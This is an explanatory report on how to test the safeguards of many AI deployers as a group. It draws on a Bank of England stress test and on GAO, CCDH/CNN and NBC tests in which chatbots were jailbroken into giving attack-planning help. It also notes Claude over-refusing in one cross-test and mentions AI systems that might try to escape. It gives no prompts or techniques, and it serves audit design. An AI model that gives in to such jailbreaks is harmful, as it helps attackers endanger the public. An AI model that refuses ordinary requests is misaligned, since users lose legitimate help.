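Regulators responded to the 2022 crisis by making LDI funds hold larger reserves of collateral. In the exercise, those reserves allowed the LDI funds to survive the first losses without having to sell gilts. But the funds then asked pension schemes for an estimated £16.5 billion to refill the reserves quickly. The schemes raised much of the money by selling corporate bonds or by withdrawing it from funds that held them.

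Pension schemes and LDI funds wanted to sell about £4 billion of sterling corporate bonds with good credit ratings. Insurers wanted to sell another £1.5 billion, and banks and investment funds about £1 billion each, for a total of £7.5 billion. Banks were willing to buy and temporarily hold about £4 billion, and five banks accounted for 85% of that amount.

Some insurers and other investors would have bought bonds once they were cheap enough, but not quickly enough to absorb the sales. The Bank concluded that selling bonds could suddenly become very difficult. It didn't find the worst kind of spiral, in which falling corporate bond prices cause many more sales.

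The gilt market held up better. Funds and pension schemes sold about £4.7 billion of gilts, which used up 70% of what banks were willing to buy before demanding better terms. But just another £0.5 billion of long-dated gilts would have used up the rest.

This result was already out of date when the Bank published it. Hedge funds had been net lenders in the gilt repo market in October 2023, but a year later they were borrowing about £50 billion. The Bank estimated that if the same shock struck then and banks cut this lending by 10%, hedge funds might sell up to £5 billion more gilts, more than doubling the total, which would have left banks with no spare capacity.

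The other figures also call for some caution. Firms described what they would do, and traders may be less willing to buy in a real crisis than they say in an exercise. Large firms were overrepresented, and the scenario was too short to test whether banks would survive a long recession. The comparison of firms' expectations is probably more reliable than the amounts in pounds, because a fund that counts on a loan and a bank that intends to refuse it can't both be right.

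The exercise also supported a facility that the Bank was preparing and that no single firm could have provided. It would let the Bank lend directly to eligible funds, insurers and pension schemes if the gilt market stopped working properly.

### A second exercise, on private markets

The Bank is now applying the same method to private markets, where investment firms buy companies or lend to them outside the public stock and bond markets. The Business Times' *BOE unveils doomsday scenario for private markets stress test* (2026) reports that 46 firms agreed to take part. In June 2026 they received a scenario of a severe global recession lasting five years. In the second year, UK output falls as much as 4% below its starting level, according to Trading Center's *Bank of England studia il contagio del credito privato* (2026).

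The Bank of England's *Private markets system-wide exploratory scenario* examines, among other things, whether one source of loans can replace another in a recession. Substitution is desirable here because a company refused by one lender may survive if it can borrow from another. Trading Center points out that if every lender assumes another will step in, the company may not get a loan.

Trading Center also reports that the Bank was close to publishing interim findings on 18 November. The final report is due in early 2027, according to the Bank of England's *Letter from the Governor to Baroness Noakes*.

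### One scenario for many AI companies

AI companies could also respond to the same scenario, such as somebody publishing a jailbreak that works on most companies' models. The organisers could ask developers, cloud hosts and resellers what they would do over the next two weeks, and what they would expect the others to do.

A developer might expect cloud hosts to install its new filter within a day, when the hosts plan to test it for a week first. Five resellers might all plan to switch to the same competitor's model, unaware that the competitor intends to stop accepting new customers. That would repeat the funds' mistake about repo, in which too many firms relied on help that wasn't available. A red team attacking one company's product probably wouldn't find either problem.

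In the second round, the organisers could tell the companies the combined effect of their plans. For example, if several companies had banned the same group of fraudsters, the others would learn that the fraudsters were now trying to open accounts with them, and could say whether they would notice.

Companies that discovered a clash could agree on a procedure in advance, since firms in the Bank's exercise predicted one another best where they had already agreed on one. In the earlier example of ten AI systems that might each try to escape, the risk depended on how quickly one company warned the other nine. Most of the companies may assume that such a warning would reach them in time.

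An AI exercise would have to be much faster than the Bank's, which took 17 months from launch to final report. Companies may release several generations of models in that time. The organisers could keep the scenario and repeat only the questions whose answers had changed.

Banks are also used to this kind of scrutiny. In the first exercise, the Bank could compare firms' answers with its own models and other data. The second exercise is voluntary, but banks must report to supervisors who have legal powers over them. Without similar powers, the organisers of an AI exercise might have to accept companies' answers unchecked.

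Adding up the answers would be harder still. The Bank could add a pension scheme's sales to an insurer's because both were in pounds. There is no obvious way to add 5,000 fraudulent emails to one set of instructions for growing a pathogen, so an AI exercise would need a separate total for each kind of harm. The Bank could also compare the estimates from both sides of a transaction, because financial firms keep matching records in which one firm's payment is another's receipt. AI companies have no matching records of a user who moves from one company to another.

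## What have tests across several AI products found so far?

In spring 2026, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, tried to get four rival chatbots to help them plan terrorist attacks. They didn't tell the companies. All four chatbots gave them usable information, each in less than 12 hours, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released on 18 November.

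The test resembles the one in which researchers ordered influenza DNA under a false name. In both, investigators approached several suppliers and judged what a customer could get. Other testers have covered more chatbots or asked far more questions, but most did not check whether the answers would work.

### Four chatbots and two kinds of attack

MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that GAO chose four widely used American products, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, based on surveys and web traffic. GAO randomly assigned two to a test about planning a bombing meant to cause mass casualties, and the other two to a test about planning an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. It ran the experiment once with each chatbot, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026).

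Every chatbot's safeguards responded at some point, for example by refusing a request or removing information. The investigators got past them with common techniques. GAO hasn't disclosed the techniques, the prompts, or which chatbot gave which answers.

All four chatbots suggested a method and a place for the attack, and three suggested when to carry it out. The investigators then checked the information by doing research, visiting sites and consulting experts, including a fire department's bomb squad commander. They judged the plans "largely viable", but with some mistakes. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) mentions inaccurate maps and an attack date when no event was scheduled. In another case, high walls would have made the targets hard to see, according to AP's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist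 attacks* (2026).

Because of these checks, GAO's 12 hours are a better estimate than FAR.AI's jailbreak prices of what it takes to get useful help. The 12 hours are also an upper limit for the group, because the same investigators might have needed less time with a chatbot they didn't try. But GAO judged only whether the information could assist with planning. It didn't test every instruction, and it says that the success of a real attack would also depend on other factors.

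Because the auditors worked covertly, they could also see how the companies reacted to a suspicious customer. IBTimes UK reports that one company suspended an investigator's account, but only after the testing had ended. Two others removed parts of the chat histories, and the auditors couldn't tell whether this was a safeguard or an error. A late suspension doesn't slow down someone who has already copied the answers, though it may still be useful if the company also warns the police.

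### What did the companies object to?

Anthropic's main complaint was that GAO had no comparison with a person working without AI. The chatbots' information wasn't new, as GAO acknowledges, so their contribution was to gather it into a plan. GAO says this took hours "rather than weeks or months", but it didn't time anyone doing the same work with a search engine. GAO told Anthropic that a controlled comparison would be useful but that measuring any gain in speed was outside the scope of the investigation.

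Without a second team using a search engine for comparison, it is unclear how much the chatbots helped. They would have saved that team an afternoon if it had needed 15 hours, but would have removed a serious obstacle if it had needed three weeks or given up. GAO's claim about weeks or months is plausible, but it is an estimate.

OpenAI complained that GAO didn't consistently separate what ChatGPT had contributed from what the investigators had added. The complaint is fair, because the investigators assembled the plans from the chatbots' answers, outside sources and their own experience. An experienced investigator may also be better than a novice at knowing what to ask next and recognising a bad answer. GAO replied that ChatGPT had in the end provided information that someone could use in an attack.

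The companies could also point to the many times their safeguards worked. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that one company's representatives discussed more than 300 prompts with GAO. They said that a third had led to harmless answers, a third to refusals, and the rest to something less harmful than the investigators wanted. Kevin Walsh of GAO said this was "almost showing off their safeguards," but added that the investigators had still got what they were after.

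OpenAI reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses and apparently found that only three fell short of its policies, so by that count more than 99% were acceptable. The figure is OpenAI's own, and harmless requests probably raise it. Even if it is correct, it doesn't contradict GAO's finding, because a patient user can collect the few answers he needs and ignore the rest. Some of the acceptable answers may also have helped, if they supplied harmless-looking parts of the plan.

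All four companies said their products had improved since the tests. OpenAI repeated the investigators' requests with its newer GPT-6 Astra model, which generally refused more often and suggested safer alternatives. Astra also refused the requests that had led to the three bad responses. This is some evidence of progress, though nobody outside OpenAI has verified it. The investigators wrote their requests for an older model and tried something else when a chatbot refused, so repeating those requests doesn't show how Astra would respond to investigators who adapted to its refusals.

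SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, objected that it does not moderate all customers the same way, and that the paid American accounts GAO used carry a lower risk than free or foreign ones. If so, the result may not apply to someone with a free account. But an attacker can pay for a subscription, so an assessor would have to test several kinds of account and report the result for the least protected one.

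### How much can four attempts establish?

Anthropic argued that the tests were too few for statistical significance and couldn't support a comparison between chatbots, and GAO agreed. A single success can't show whether a chatbot gives in to such investigators every time or only, say, 5% of the time.

The four results together are stronger evidence. If the attempts were independent and each had the same chance of success $p$, the chance of four successes would be $p^4$, which is below 5% unless $p$ is at least 0.47. So the average chance of success is probably not tiny for investigators with these skills, though this calculation treats the two scenarios and the four chatbots as interchangeable.

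The lack of a ranking hardly matters for assessing the group, because a would-be attacker needs only one chatbot, and at least two of the four gave usable help for each kind of attack. If GAO had tested more deployers, the result could have been worse but not better, because attackers could still use the chatbots that gave help. The choice of famous products would have mattered much more if all four had passed. Hassan would then have known that four large companies could resist these investigators, but not whether the investigators could have got the same help from a small website or a downloaded model.

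Even without the chatbots' names, readers can see how the group did, and they don't learn which chatbot to use for which attack. The companies need the details to fix their products, and Anthropic asked for more of them so that it could reproduce the results. ABC News reports that GAO shared its findings with the companies on request.

### Ten chatbots and a thirteen-year-old

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that campaigns on online harm, and the broadcaster CNN tested ten chatbots in November and December 2025. According to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*, the researchers created accounts as 13-year-old boys. In these roles, they showed signs of distress, mentioned past attacks, then asked about targets and weapons. The Indian Express' *From school maps to metal shrapnel* reports that the 18 scenarios, nine set in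 the United States and nine in Ireland, included school shootings, political assassinations and bombings.

The sample included the large companies' chatbots (ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Meta AI and Copilot) as well as DeepSeek, Perplexity and Snapchat's My AI. It also included Character.AI and Replika, where users talk to invented characters or companions.

Eight of the ten products usually helped. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that Perplexity helped 100% of the time and Meta AI 97%. Only Claude and My AI refused more than half of the time. Claude had the best result, refusing 68% of requests according to AI CERTs, a company that sells AI certifications.

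An assessor can turn these figures into very different scores for the group:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Share of chatbots that refused more than half of the time | 20% |
| Share that refused at least 90% of the time | 0% |
| Highest refusal rate | 68% |
| Weakest link (share of requests that Perplexity didn't help with) | 0% |

Perplexity helped every time, so a boy who asked all ten chatbots had a 100% chance of getting help. This holds whether or not the chatbots' failures were independent.

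The results also depend on whether responses or scenarios are counted. AI CERTs says the researchers collected 720 responses, which makes 72 per chatbot and an average of four per scenario. At Meta AI's rate of 97%, about two of its 72 responses didn't help. The Indian Express reports that Meta AI assisted in all 18 scenarios. These figures can both be true if another response did help in each scenario where one didn't.

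Claude's score would be even more sensitive to this choice. It didn't refuse about 23 of the 72 requests. If there were exactly four responses per scenario, those 23 could have come from as few as six scenarios or from all 18, so the share of scenarios in which Claude refused every time could be anywhere from zero to 67%. The 23 responses weren't necessarily all harmful. Voronoi (2026), a site that publishes data graphics, shows that the researchers sorted responses into three groups, so some may have been neither a refusal nor real help.

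Which chatbot is weakest also depends on the type of harm. Most of the chatbots gave information without urging the user to act on it. The Indian Express reports that Character.AI "actively encouraged" violence seven times and also helped with the planning in six of those cases. For a distressed teenager, encouragement may well be more dangerous than directions he could find on a map. Character.AI replied that it displays prominent disclaimers and that conversations with its characters are fictional.

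Claude was included in both tests and did much better in the one by CCDH and CNN. It refused most of the requests from supposed 13-year-olds, yet a few months later GAO's investigators got usable information from it and the other three chatbots. The model may have changed in between, but a simpler explanation is that the tests measured different things. CCDH and CNN put the same short scenarios to every chatbot, while GAO's investigators spent hours looking for a way round each refusal. A chatbot's high refusal rate with ordinary users is therefore weak evidence that it will keep refusing a determined one.

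### What would a usage-weighted score need?

A distressed teenager probably asks the chatbot he already uses, so for this harm a usage-weighted score is more informative than the weakest link.

A Pew Research Center survey of 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 found that 59% used ChatGPT, 23% Gemini, 20% Meta AI and 14% Copilot, according to Maruccia's *New poll shows 30% of US teens interact with chatbots every day*. All four were among the eight chatbots that usually helped in the test, so counting by usage instead of by product would probably make the result worse than eight in ten.

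These percentages can't serve as weights. They add up to 116%, so some teenagers must use more than one chatbot, and a teenager who tried Copilot once seems to count as much as one who talks to ChatGPT every night. A weighted figure would require the number of conversations young people have with each of the ten chatbots, and each chatbot's rate of harmful help. The number of conversations about violence would be even better, but only the companies could supply it, and they would need to know their users' ages.

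The weights also change quickly. The research company Comscore tracks the AI use of a panel of more than half a million people. Digiday's *Comscore data shows how AI discovery is splintering beyond ChatGPT* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's share of the panel's prompts fell from 70% to 50% between January and June 2026, while Gemini's rose from 17% to 30% and Claude's from 2% to 11%.

Suppose Claude were the only chatbot in that panel with adequate safeguards. The share of prompts going to an adequately protected chatbot would have risen from 2% to 11% in six months without any change in safeguards. People who moved to Claude would be better protected, but someone looking for the least careful chatbot would notice no difference. An assessor who publishes a weighted score should therefore say how much of any change comes from users switching chatbots and how much from better safeguards.

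### One company can have strong and weak models

Both of these tests scored chatbots as if each company had one product, but many companies offer several models with different levels of protection. In October 2025, NBC News tried a simple jailbreak on several OpenAI models, according to the Romanian news agency Mediafax. The jailbreak failed in all 20 attempts on GPT-5, ChatGPT's main model at the time. Two smaller models also available in ChatGPT, o4-mini and GPT-5 mini, gave dangerous answers in almost half of the attempts. OpenAI's two downloadable models did so in 97%.

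OpenAI could have scored anywhere from 0% to 97%, depending on which of its models the tester chose. A user who can choose among these models will pick one that answers, without needing to switch to another company. The downloadable models may be less capable, so their answers may be less useful. Still, a test that covers only each company's best-protected model will overstate how well the group is protected.

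The same reporters found that Claude, Gemini and Grok refused to provide dangerous information. About six months later, GAO got usable attack information from all three and from ChatGPT. The two tests covered different subjects and models, but NBC News had also used only one technique, and resisting one technique is much easier than resisting people who can try several. Even 20 refusals in 20 attempts leave a good deal of doubt. If GPT-5 gave in to that jailbreak one time in eight, it would still have about a 7% chance of refusing all 20 times.

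Similar contrasts appeared when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models and published the results in August 2025. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*, Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 was better aligned with safety goals than Anthropic's own models, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 offered little resistance to requests for help with terrorist attacks and biological weapons. OpenAI found that Claude was more prone to some jailbreaks than OpenAI's models.

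It also found that Claude refused up to 70% of the time in tests meant to provoke false statements. Refusing prevents some errors but makes the chatbot much less useful, so a score based only on refusals would have overrated Claude. Both companies warned that these were artificial stress tests. Anthropic added that its set-up may have disadvantaged OpenAI's models in tasks using outside tools.

It's encouraging that each company published results that made its competitor look better in some respects. But the exchange covered only two developers, the ones most willing to be examined. An assessor of the whole group would learn more from examining those that declined.

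### What do the companies' documents add?

Reading safety policies takes less work than attacking chatbots, so researchers can compare more companies on more points. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the source of the misuse grades quoted earlier, scored 12 companies on 65 criteria. The median company scored 18% overall. The researchers calculated that a company that copied the best practice among the 12 on every criterion would score 51%.

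The second figure is more interesting for assessing the group. It means that most companies could improve a great deal by copying one another. It also means that even the best of the existing policies lacked about half of what the researchers were looking for, so copying couldn't supply it. In a failure matrix, these gaps would look like rows on which every company fails.

However, no user benefits from the combined 51%, because someone who talks to one company's chatbot doesn't get the best practices of the other 11. The figure is best read as a target for individual companies.

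The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, publishes an AI Safety Index in which outside experts grade companies. As with the framework scores, the average grade can rise even if the worst companies don't change. Neither the grades nor the framework scores can detect a policy that a company fails to follow, or a good safeguard that it never wrote down.

GAO obtained attack information from the products of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the three companies with the highest framework scores for misuse. Their policies may still be useful, because they deal mainly with catastrophic risks, such as new biological weapons. The companies may protect their models more strictly against those risks than against a car bomb or an attack on the grid. GAO didn't test for biological weapons, so its result is weak evidence about the safeguards the companies have probably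 spent the most on.

### Beyond the best-known chatbots

An assessor of biological weapons risk would also have to look at specialised software, such as models that design proteins or predict the effects of mutations. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, surveyed 375 biological AI models and found safeguards on only 3% of them.

That measures coverage across a much larger population than four or ten chatbots, and it is far below the 80% that IFP wants from DNA companies. But it is hard to convert into risk, because many of these models may be harmless and others may be useful only to someone with a laboratory and years of training. If only 20 of the 375 could help with a weapon, the same 3% could mean 55% coverage of those 20, if they included all 11 models with safeguards, or zero coverage, if they included none.

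The chatbot tests, by contrast, examined in some detail what users could get but covered very few of the places where they could get it. Of the tests described here, only NBC News' included downloadable models, all from one developer. The ten chatbots that CCDH and CNN tested were all popular consumer products. None of the results can be extended to resellers, smaller hosts of open-weight models, or the many companion apps other than Character.AI and Replika.

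### How bad is too bad?

None of these testers decided in advance how much risk from the group would be acceptable. This matters little when eight of ten chatbots usually help a tester posing as a child plan an attack, because almost nobody would call that adequate. It would matter a lot if a later test found two failures in ten. The 20% ceiling for tobacco shops would allow that result, but a teenager could find the two chatbots that failed in a few minutes.

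GAO's result is harder to compare with a standard because it includes no number that could fall as the chatbots get safer. If the companies double the time that investigators need from 12 hours to 24, all four chatbots might pass a repeat test with the same 12-hour limit. Without a limit, all four might fail again, which would be an equally accurate result for the same improvement.

The companies' claims of progress are also hard to judge unless the tests are repeated. After the CCDH and CNN results, Meta said it had made an unspecified fix, Microsoft said it had improved Copilot, and Google and OpenAI pointed to newer models. GAO tested three of the ten chatbots a few months later, but its investigators were adults who asked different questions and persisted for hours, so its results can't show whether those chatbots had become safer for a 13-year-old. Hassan, who will chair the Senate's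 homeland security committee in the new Congress, plans an early hearing on AI safety and has said she will look into requiring more rigorous testing.

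## How would a test of all AI deployers be built?

Nobody seems to have published a protocol for testing AI deployers as a group. The closest guides deal with one developer at a time. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* asks a developer to state what its safeguards must prevent, describe them, gather evidence that they work, plan regular reassessments, and then decide whether all this is enough. The seven steps below extend that sequence to many deployers and borrow from tobacco inspections, test orders for DNA, and academic audits of chatbots, but nobody has tried them together.

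### 1. Name the harm, the user and the budget

Suppose a government wants to know whether AI products make investment fraud too easy. The AI Security Institute advises developers to turn a usage rule, such as a ban on cyberattacks, into a requirement that safeguards prevent that use, and to specify which attackers the safeguards must stop. For deployers as a group, the requirement might be that all their safeguards together must stop someone with $500, 40 hours and no programming skills from getting a convincing website for a fake investment firm and messages that persuade sceptical victims.

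The budget determines which deployers matter. $500 will pay for several subscriptions, or for renting a computer that can run a downloadable (open-weight) model, while $20 may not. Skill matters even more, because someone who knows how to retrain an open-weight model faces hardly any safeguards. Some developers try to make these models resist harmful changes, but *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that further training on fewer than 100 examples can undo this. It would make sense to run the test for two users, one who can program and one who can't, and to report the results separately.

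Since the testers can't hire real fraudsters, they need a red team to stand in for them. In the safety case by Clymer and colleagues, its members must be more competent on average than the novices they represent, with comparable resources and a good incentive to succeed. The test then errs towards overstating the danger. The testers also need to define success. A fraud investigator could grade each website without knowing which product made it, and count it only if she thinks it would fool an ordinary investor.

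### 2. List the deployers

No complete register of AI deployers exists, partly because in most countries nobody needs permission to put a chatbot on a website. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) cites a count of more than 10,000 websites that use chatbot plugins from outside suppliers, many of them for customer service.

China comes closest to having a register. Generative AI services there must complete a filing if they could influence public opinion or mobilise people. By 28 February 2026, 796 services had done so and another 481 applications or functions had registered, according to Digital Policy Alert. The regulator began a campaign against improper AI products in April, and Global Times' *Chinese internet regulator announces progress in AI rectification campaign* reports that it removed more than 14,000 of them in the first phase, about eleven times the number of entries on the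 register. The comparison is rough because the 14,000 include websites and AI agents, and the campaign also targeted faults such as missing labels. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) later reported further action against more than 2,400 websites and apps, and said that phone makers' app stores were rechecking apps they had already listed.

Elsewhere, the testers would have to assemble a list from developers' own products, cloud hosts' catalogues, app stores, web searches and collections of downloadable models. Each source has gaps. *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026) searched Apple's App Store for terms such as "chatbot" and "AI assistant", found 568 listings and narrowed them to 344 apps. That search might have missed apps described as tutors or girlfriends.

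Self-hosted models are the hardest to count. SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers* describes a joint project with Censys, a company that scans the internet. Over 293 days, they found 175,000 publicly accessible computers running Ollama, a free program for hosting open-weight models. The computers were in 130 countries, with a little over 30% in China (The Hacker News, 2026). A separate investigation, Censys' *Ollama Drama*, found only 10,600. The larger figure includes every computer that appeared at any point in the 293 days, and a core of 23,000 produced most of the activity. The search method also matters. More than a quarter of the 10,600 didn't use Ollama's default port (the numbered channel on which a program normally receives connections), so a scan of that port alone would have missed them.

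The testers can list the models on the 175,000 computers and run their own copy of each. They don't have to visit every computer, because if a thousand of them run the same model without any filter, they all offer a fraudster much the same thing.

#### How many deployers are missing?

Biologists who want to know how many fish live in a lake catch some, mark them, release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The testers could do the same with two lists. If the first contains $n_1$ deployers, the second $n_2$, and $m$ appear on both, the estimated total is

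$$\hat N=\frac{n_1n_2}{m}$$

Suppose an app store search finds 150 deployers, a web search finds 100, and 50 are on both lists. The app store search found half of the deployers on the web list, so it presumably found about half of all deployers, which makes the total about 300. The two lists together contain 200, so about 100 are missing.

This assumes that a deployer missing from one list is no more likely to be missing from the other. But a service that fraudsters advertise only in private chat groups will be missing from both, so the true number is probably higher than the estimate.

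The estimate also depends on recognising the same deployer under two names. In the example above, if the testers failed to match ten of the 50 shared deployers, their estimate would rise from 300 to 375. *Invisible to the Machine* (2026), an audit of AI recommendations against a complete census of restaurants, cafes and bars, had a similar problem. A business's presence in outside data services at first seemed to increase its odds of a recommendation by 70%, but the effect disappeared after the researchers corrected errors in matching names.

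### 3. Choose the measure

For the scam, the testers could use two measures. The first is the least money and time needed to get the result from any deployer or combination of deployers, since a fraudster who shops around needs only one to give in. The second is the share of deployers that give in, since many would-be fraudsters probably try only the chatbots they know.

The testers should also send every deployer some innocent requests, such as help with a website for a real financial adviser, so that a deployer can't do well by refusing everything. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026), a paper on AI assistants for biology, recommends that audits separately report how much a safeguard burdens harmless users and how well it distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones.

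### 4. Decide whom to sample

Suppose the testers choose 60 deployers at random and none fails. The largest failing share $p$ that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, solves

$$(1-p)^{60}=0.05$$

which gives 4.9%. For a list of only 200 the limit is slightly lower, at eight deployers or 4%, because the testers have already cleared nearly a third of the list. If the test catches a weak deployer only 80% of the time, the 4.9% rises to 6.1%.

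That is a strong result about deployers in general, but it gives little information about the weakest one. If exactly one of the 200 is unprotected, a random sample of 60 misses it 70% of the time. For a 95% chance of including it, the sample would need 190 deployers.

The limit also applies only to deployers on the list. If another 100 are missing from the list and all of them might be weak, the testers can conclude only that no more than 108 of the 300 deployers, or 36%, are weak.

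#### Searching for the weakest

To support a claim about the weakest deployer, testers have to search for that deployer as a fraudster would. They could give several people $500 and 40 hours each and let them search wherever they like, including forums where fraudsters swap tips, reviews that praise a chatbot for never refusing, and collections of models that hobbyists have altered. Simple text searches are sometimes enough. *Position*, the paper on AI-generated child sexual abuse material, cites research that used them to find "nudifying" apps, which make fake naked pictures of real people.

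If one searcher gets a working scam from any deployer, the deployers fail as a group. If no searcher does, the result shows only that this amount of searching didn't find a weak deployer, and one may still exist. If one does exist, and each of six searchers independently has a 40% chance of finding it, all six will miss it about 5% of the time. That chance could be higher if they all start with the same search engine, because they may all miss it for the same reason.

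The study of chatbot apps in Apple's store used a different stopping rule. It examined apps in batches until further batches contained no new kind of privacy or security control, and stopped after 87 of the 344 apps. This is a sensible way to learn which controls are common, but not to find a single dangerous app, which a random sample of that size would miss 75% of the time.

Testers can combine the random sample and the search by examining a larger share of the deployers that look weak. Suppose 20 of the 200 deployers look weak because they advertise a lack of rules or run altered models. The testers examine all 20, plus a random 40 of the other 180. Eight of the 20 fail, and so does one of the 40. The raw failure rate of nine in 60, or 15%, is too high for the whole list because the weak-looking deployers are overrepresented. Each of the 40 stands for 4.5 deployers, so the corrected estimate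 is 12.5 failures in 200, or about 6%.

For harm to ordinary users, such as bad advice about pensions, the testers should sample by usage instead, so that a product with half the conversations gets half the draws. Such a sample will rarely include obscure products. A deployer with 0.1% of usage has a 6% chance of appearing in 60 draws.

### 5. Test covertly, with a common protocol and safe tasks

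The testers should pose as ordinary customers, as GAO's investigators did, because a deployer that recognises a tester can treat that tester differently. They then have to choose whether to test the product that customers see or the programming interface (API) through which software sends requests to a model.

Repeated tests are faster and easier through an API. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), 30 simulated users with different profiles each talked three times to each of nine models through OpenRouter, for a total of 810 conversations. Testing 60 deployers with the same protocol would take 5,400 conversations.

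A product may have filters, instructions and account checks that the API lacks. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), a study of shopping advice, therefore audited ChatGPT and Gemini through both the product and the API instead of using one as a substitute for the other. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) accepts tests on a copy of a chatbot when auditors lack the resources to question the real one by hand, but calls for at least a small manual check that the two behave alike. A test of safeguards that used only the API would be hard to defend, because the safeguards may be what differs between the API and the product.

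The testers should also record the whole route from the application to the model. In *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift*, two set-ups with added safeguards appeared to pass, but the model provider's own behaviour accounted for 55.3 points of improvement, and the added safeguards for 0.0 and −4.3 points. If 40 of the 60 sampled deployers rely on one host's filter, their 40 passes mostly reflect that one filter, and all 40 may fail at once if the host changes it.

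Every tester needs to allow the same number of attempts, because that number can greatly affect the result. Bengio and colleagues report that sophisticated attackers who get ten tries at a prompt injection (an input designed to get round a model's safeguards) succeed about half the time. If the tries were independent, each would succeed about 7% of the time. A tester who allowed one try could then report a failure rate of about 7% for the same model that another tester, allowing ten, reported at about 50%.

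Identical wording would be a mistake, however, because sixty copies of the same message could reveal the test, and a fixed script can't respond to a refusal. A reasonable compromise is a common set of tasks in varied wording, followed by a free session in which the tester has, say, four hours to get the answer by any method. The common tasks allow comparisons between deployers, and the free session is closer to what a determined fraudster does.

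#### Tasks that hurt nobody

Testers can easily devise a safe version of the scam. They invent an investment firm, never put its website online, and send the messages only to one another. The deployer can't tell that there are no real victims, so its safeguards should react as they would to a real fraud.

Some harms have no such stand-in. Generating child sexual abuse material is illegal in the United States even for a test, so developers either use substitutes, which *Position* calls "proxy concepts", or don't test at all. *Position* tried one substitute by training image models on blonde people without glasses and on people with glasses who weren't blonde. The models could then produce blonde people with glasses, so a model can evidently combine two harmless subjects into something its training data never contained. But no filter blocks images of people for wearing glasses, so this substitute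 can test what a model is able to generate but not what a deployer's safeguards would stop.

Of the groups the paper considers, only law enforcement can legally run the real test, and it may lack the money or expertise. The paper recommends that policymakers create a secure way for a few vetted institutions to run the test. Other testers could also use those institutions' results on a handful of products to check how well the substitutes predict the real test's results.

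### 6. State the pass level and the precision beforehand

If the testers find two failures among 60 deployers and set no rule beforehand, they can decide afterwards that two is acceptable, or that one of them wasn't a real failure. *Invisible to the Machine* registered its hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting its main data. It cites earlier work which found that auditors in this kind of study often make arbitrary choices and don't disclose them.

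The testers also have to decide how many failures to allow. If the group passes, each rule in the table gives 95% confidence that no more than about 5% of a long list of deployers are weak. The rules differ in how likely a group that deserves to pass, with 2% weak deployers, is to pass.

| Deployers tested | Failures allowed | Chance that a group with 2% weak deployers passes |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 30% |
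| 93 | 1 | 44% |
| 181 | 4 | 70% |

A small test with no failures allowed takes little work, but it would fail this fairly good group more than half the time. A larger test is fairer to the deployers without making a bad group more likely to pass.

The pass level should also include a safety margin. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) explains that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires one, because models may improve after the assessment, tests may miss some of what a model can do, and people may later get round the safeguards. The paper finds that developers often leave the margin out. Suppose the limit in the scam example is that the fraudster must need more than 40 hours. If the testers expect that a shortcut published before the next test will halve the work, the group should pass only if the red team needs more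 than 80 hours.

#### Where could the pass level come from?

Ziosi and colleagues point out that in American aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration, not the companies, sets the acceptable rate of catastrophic accidents. A regulator could likewise set a limit on the total risk from all AI deployers and give each deployer a share of it.

Dividing the budget among deployers is the difficult part. If every deployer gets an equal share, a company can split itself into ten and claim ten shares. If shares follow usage, a small host with 0.1% of the market gets a thousandth of the budget, and it could hardly show that it stays within so little. Each new deployer would also reduce everyone else's share. A budget is most useful for accidents, where the harm grows roughly with usage, and less suitable for deliberate misuse, because attackers don't spread themselves evenly among deployers.

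Ziosi and colleagues also describe a principle from traditional risk management under which a harmful change is acceptable if risk falls at least as much elsewhere. A large deployer's improvement could make up for a small one's lapse in the case of bad pension advice, but not in the case of the scam, because the fraudster would use the deployer that had lapsed.

A pre-AI baseline avoids dividing anything. A second team would attempt the same scam with the same budget but without chatbots or other generative AI. If it needs 60 hours and the team with today's AI needs 30, AI has halved the work. The regulator could then compare that reduction with a limit it has set, perhaps a quarter. This would supply the comparison that Anthropic found missing from GAO's test. However, it requires paying for a second team, and working without AI gets harder each year as ordinary search engines and software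 add AI features.

The third option is a coverage target, such as IFP's goal that more than 80% of DNA companies screen their orders and customers. Such a target is simple for deployers to understand, and testers can check it with a random sample. But, as in the DNA and tobacco examples, it offers little protection against someone who can easily try one deployer after another. It is more useful when most users try only one product.

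For the scam, the baseline seems the best of the three, because it measures how much easier AI has made the crime. The regulator could also set more than one threshold. Safety engineers often distinguish risks that nobody may accept, risks that a company must reduce as far as is reasonably practicable, and risks low enough to leave alone. A group that holds out for 15 hours might fail outright, while one that holds out for 50 would have to make any improvement that isn't too expensive.

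### 7. Repeat the test

A deployer can change its model or its filter on any day, and a new open-weight model can change the result for the whole group. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* found that the model provider had a large effect, but says even this effect needs retesting at other times before anyone treats it as stable.

The testers could test five deployers a month instead of 60 once a year. If a widely used filter broke and left half of all deployers unprotected, five random tests would have a 97% chance of including at least one unprotected deployer. With annual testing, the testers might not discover the problem for eleven months. Each month, they should retest some deployers to see how they have changed and use the remaining tests on deployers they haven't tested before, including any that have just opened.

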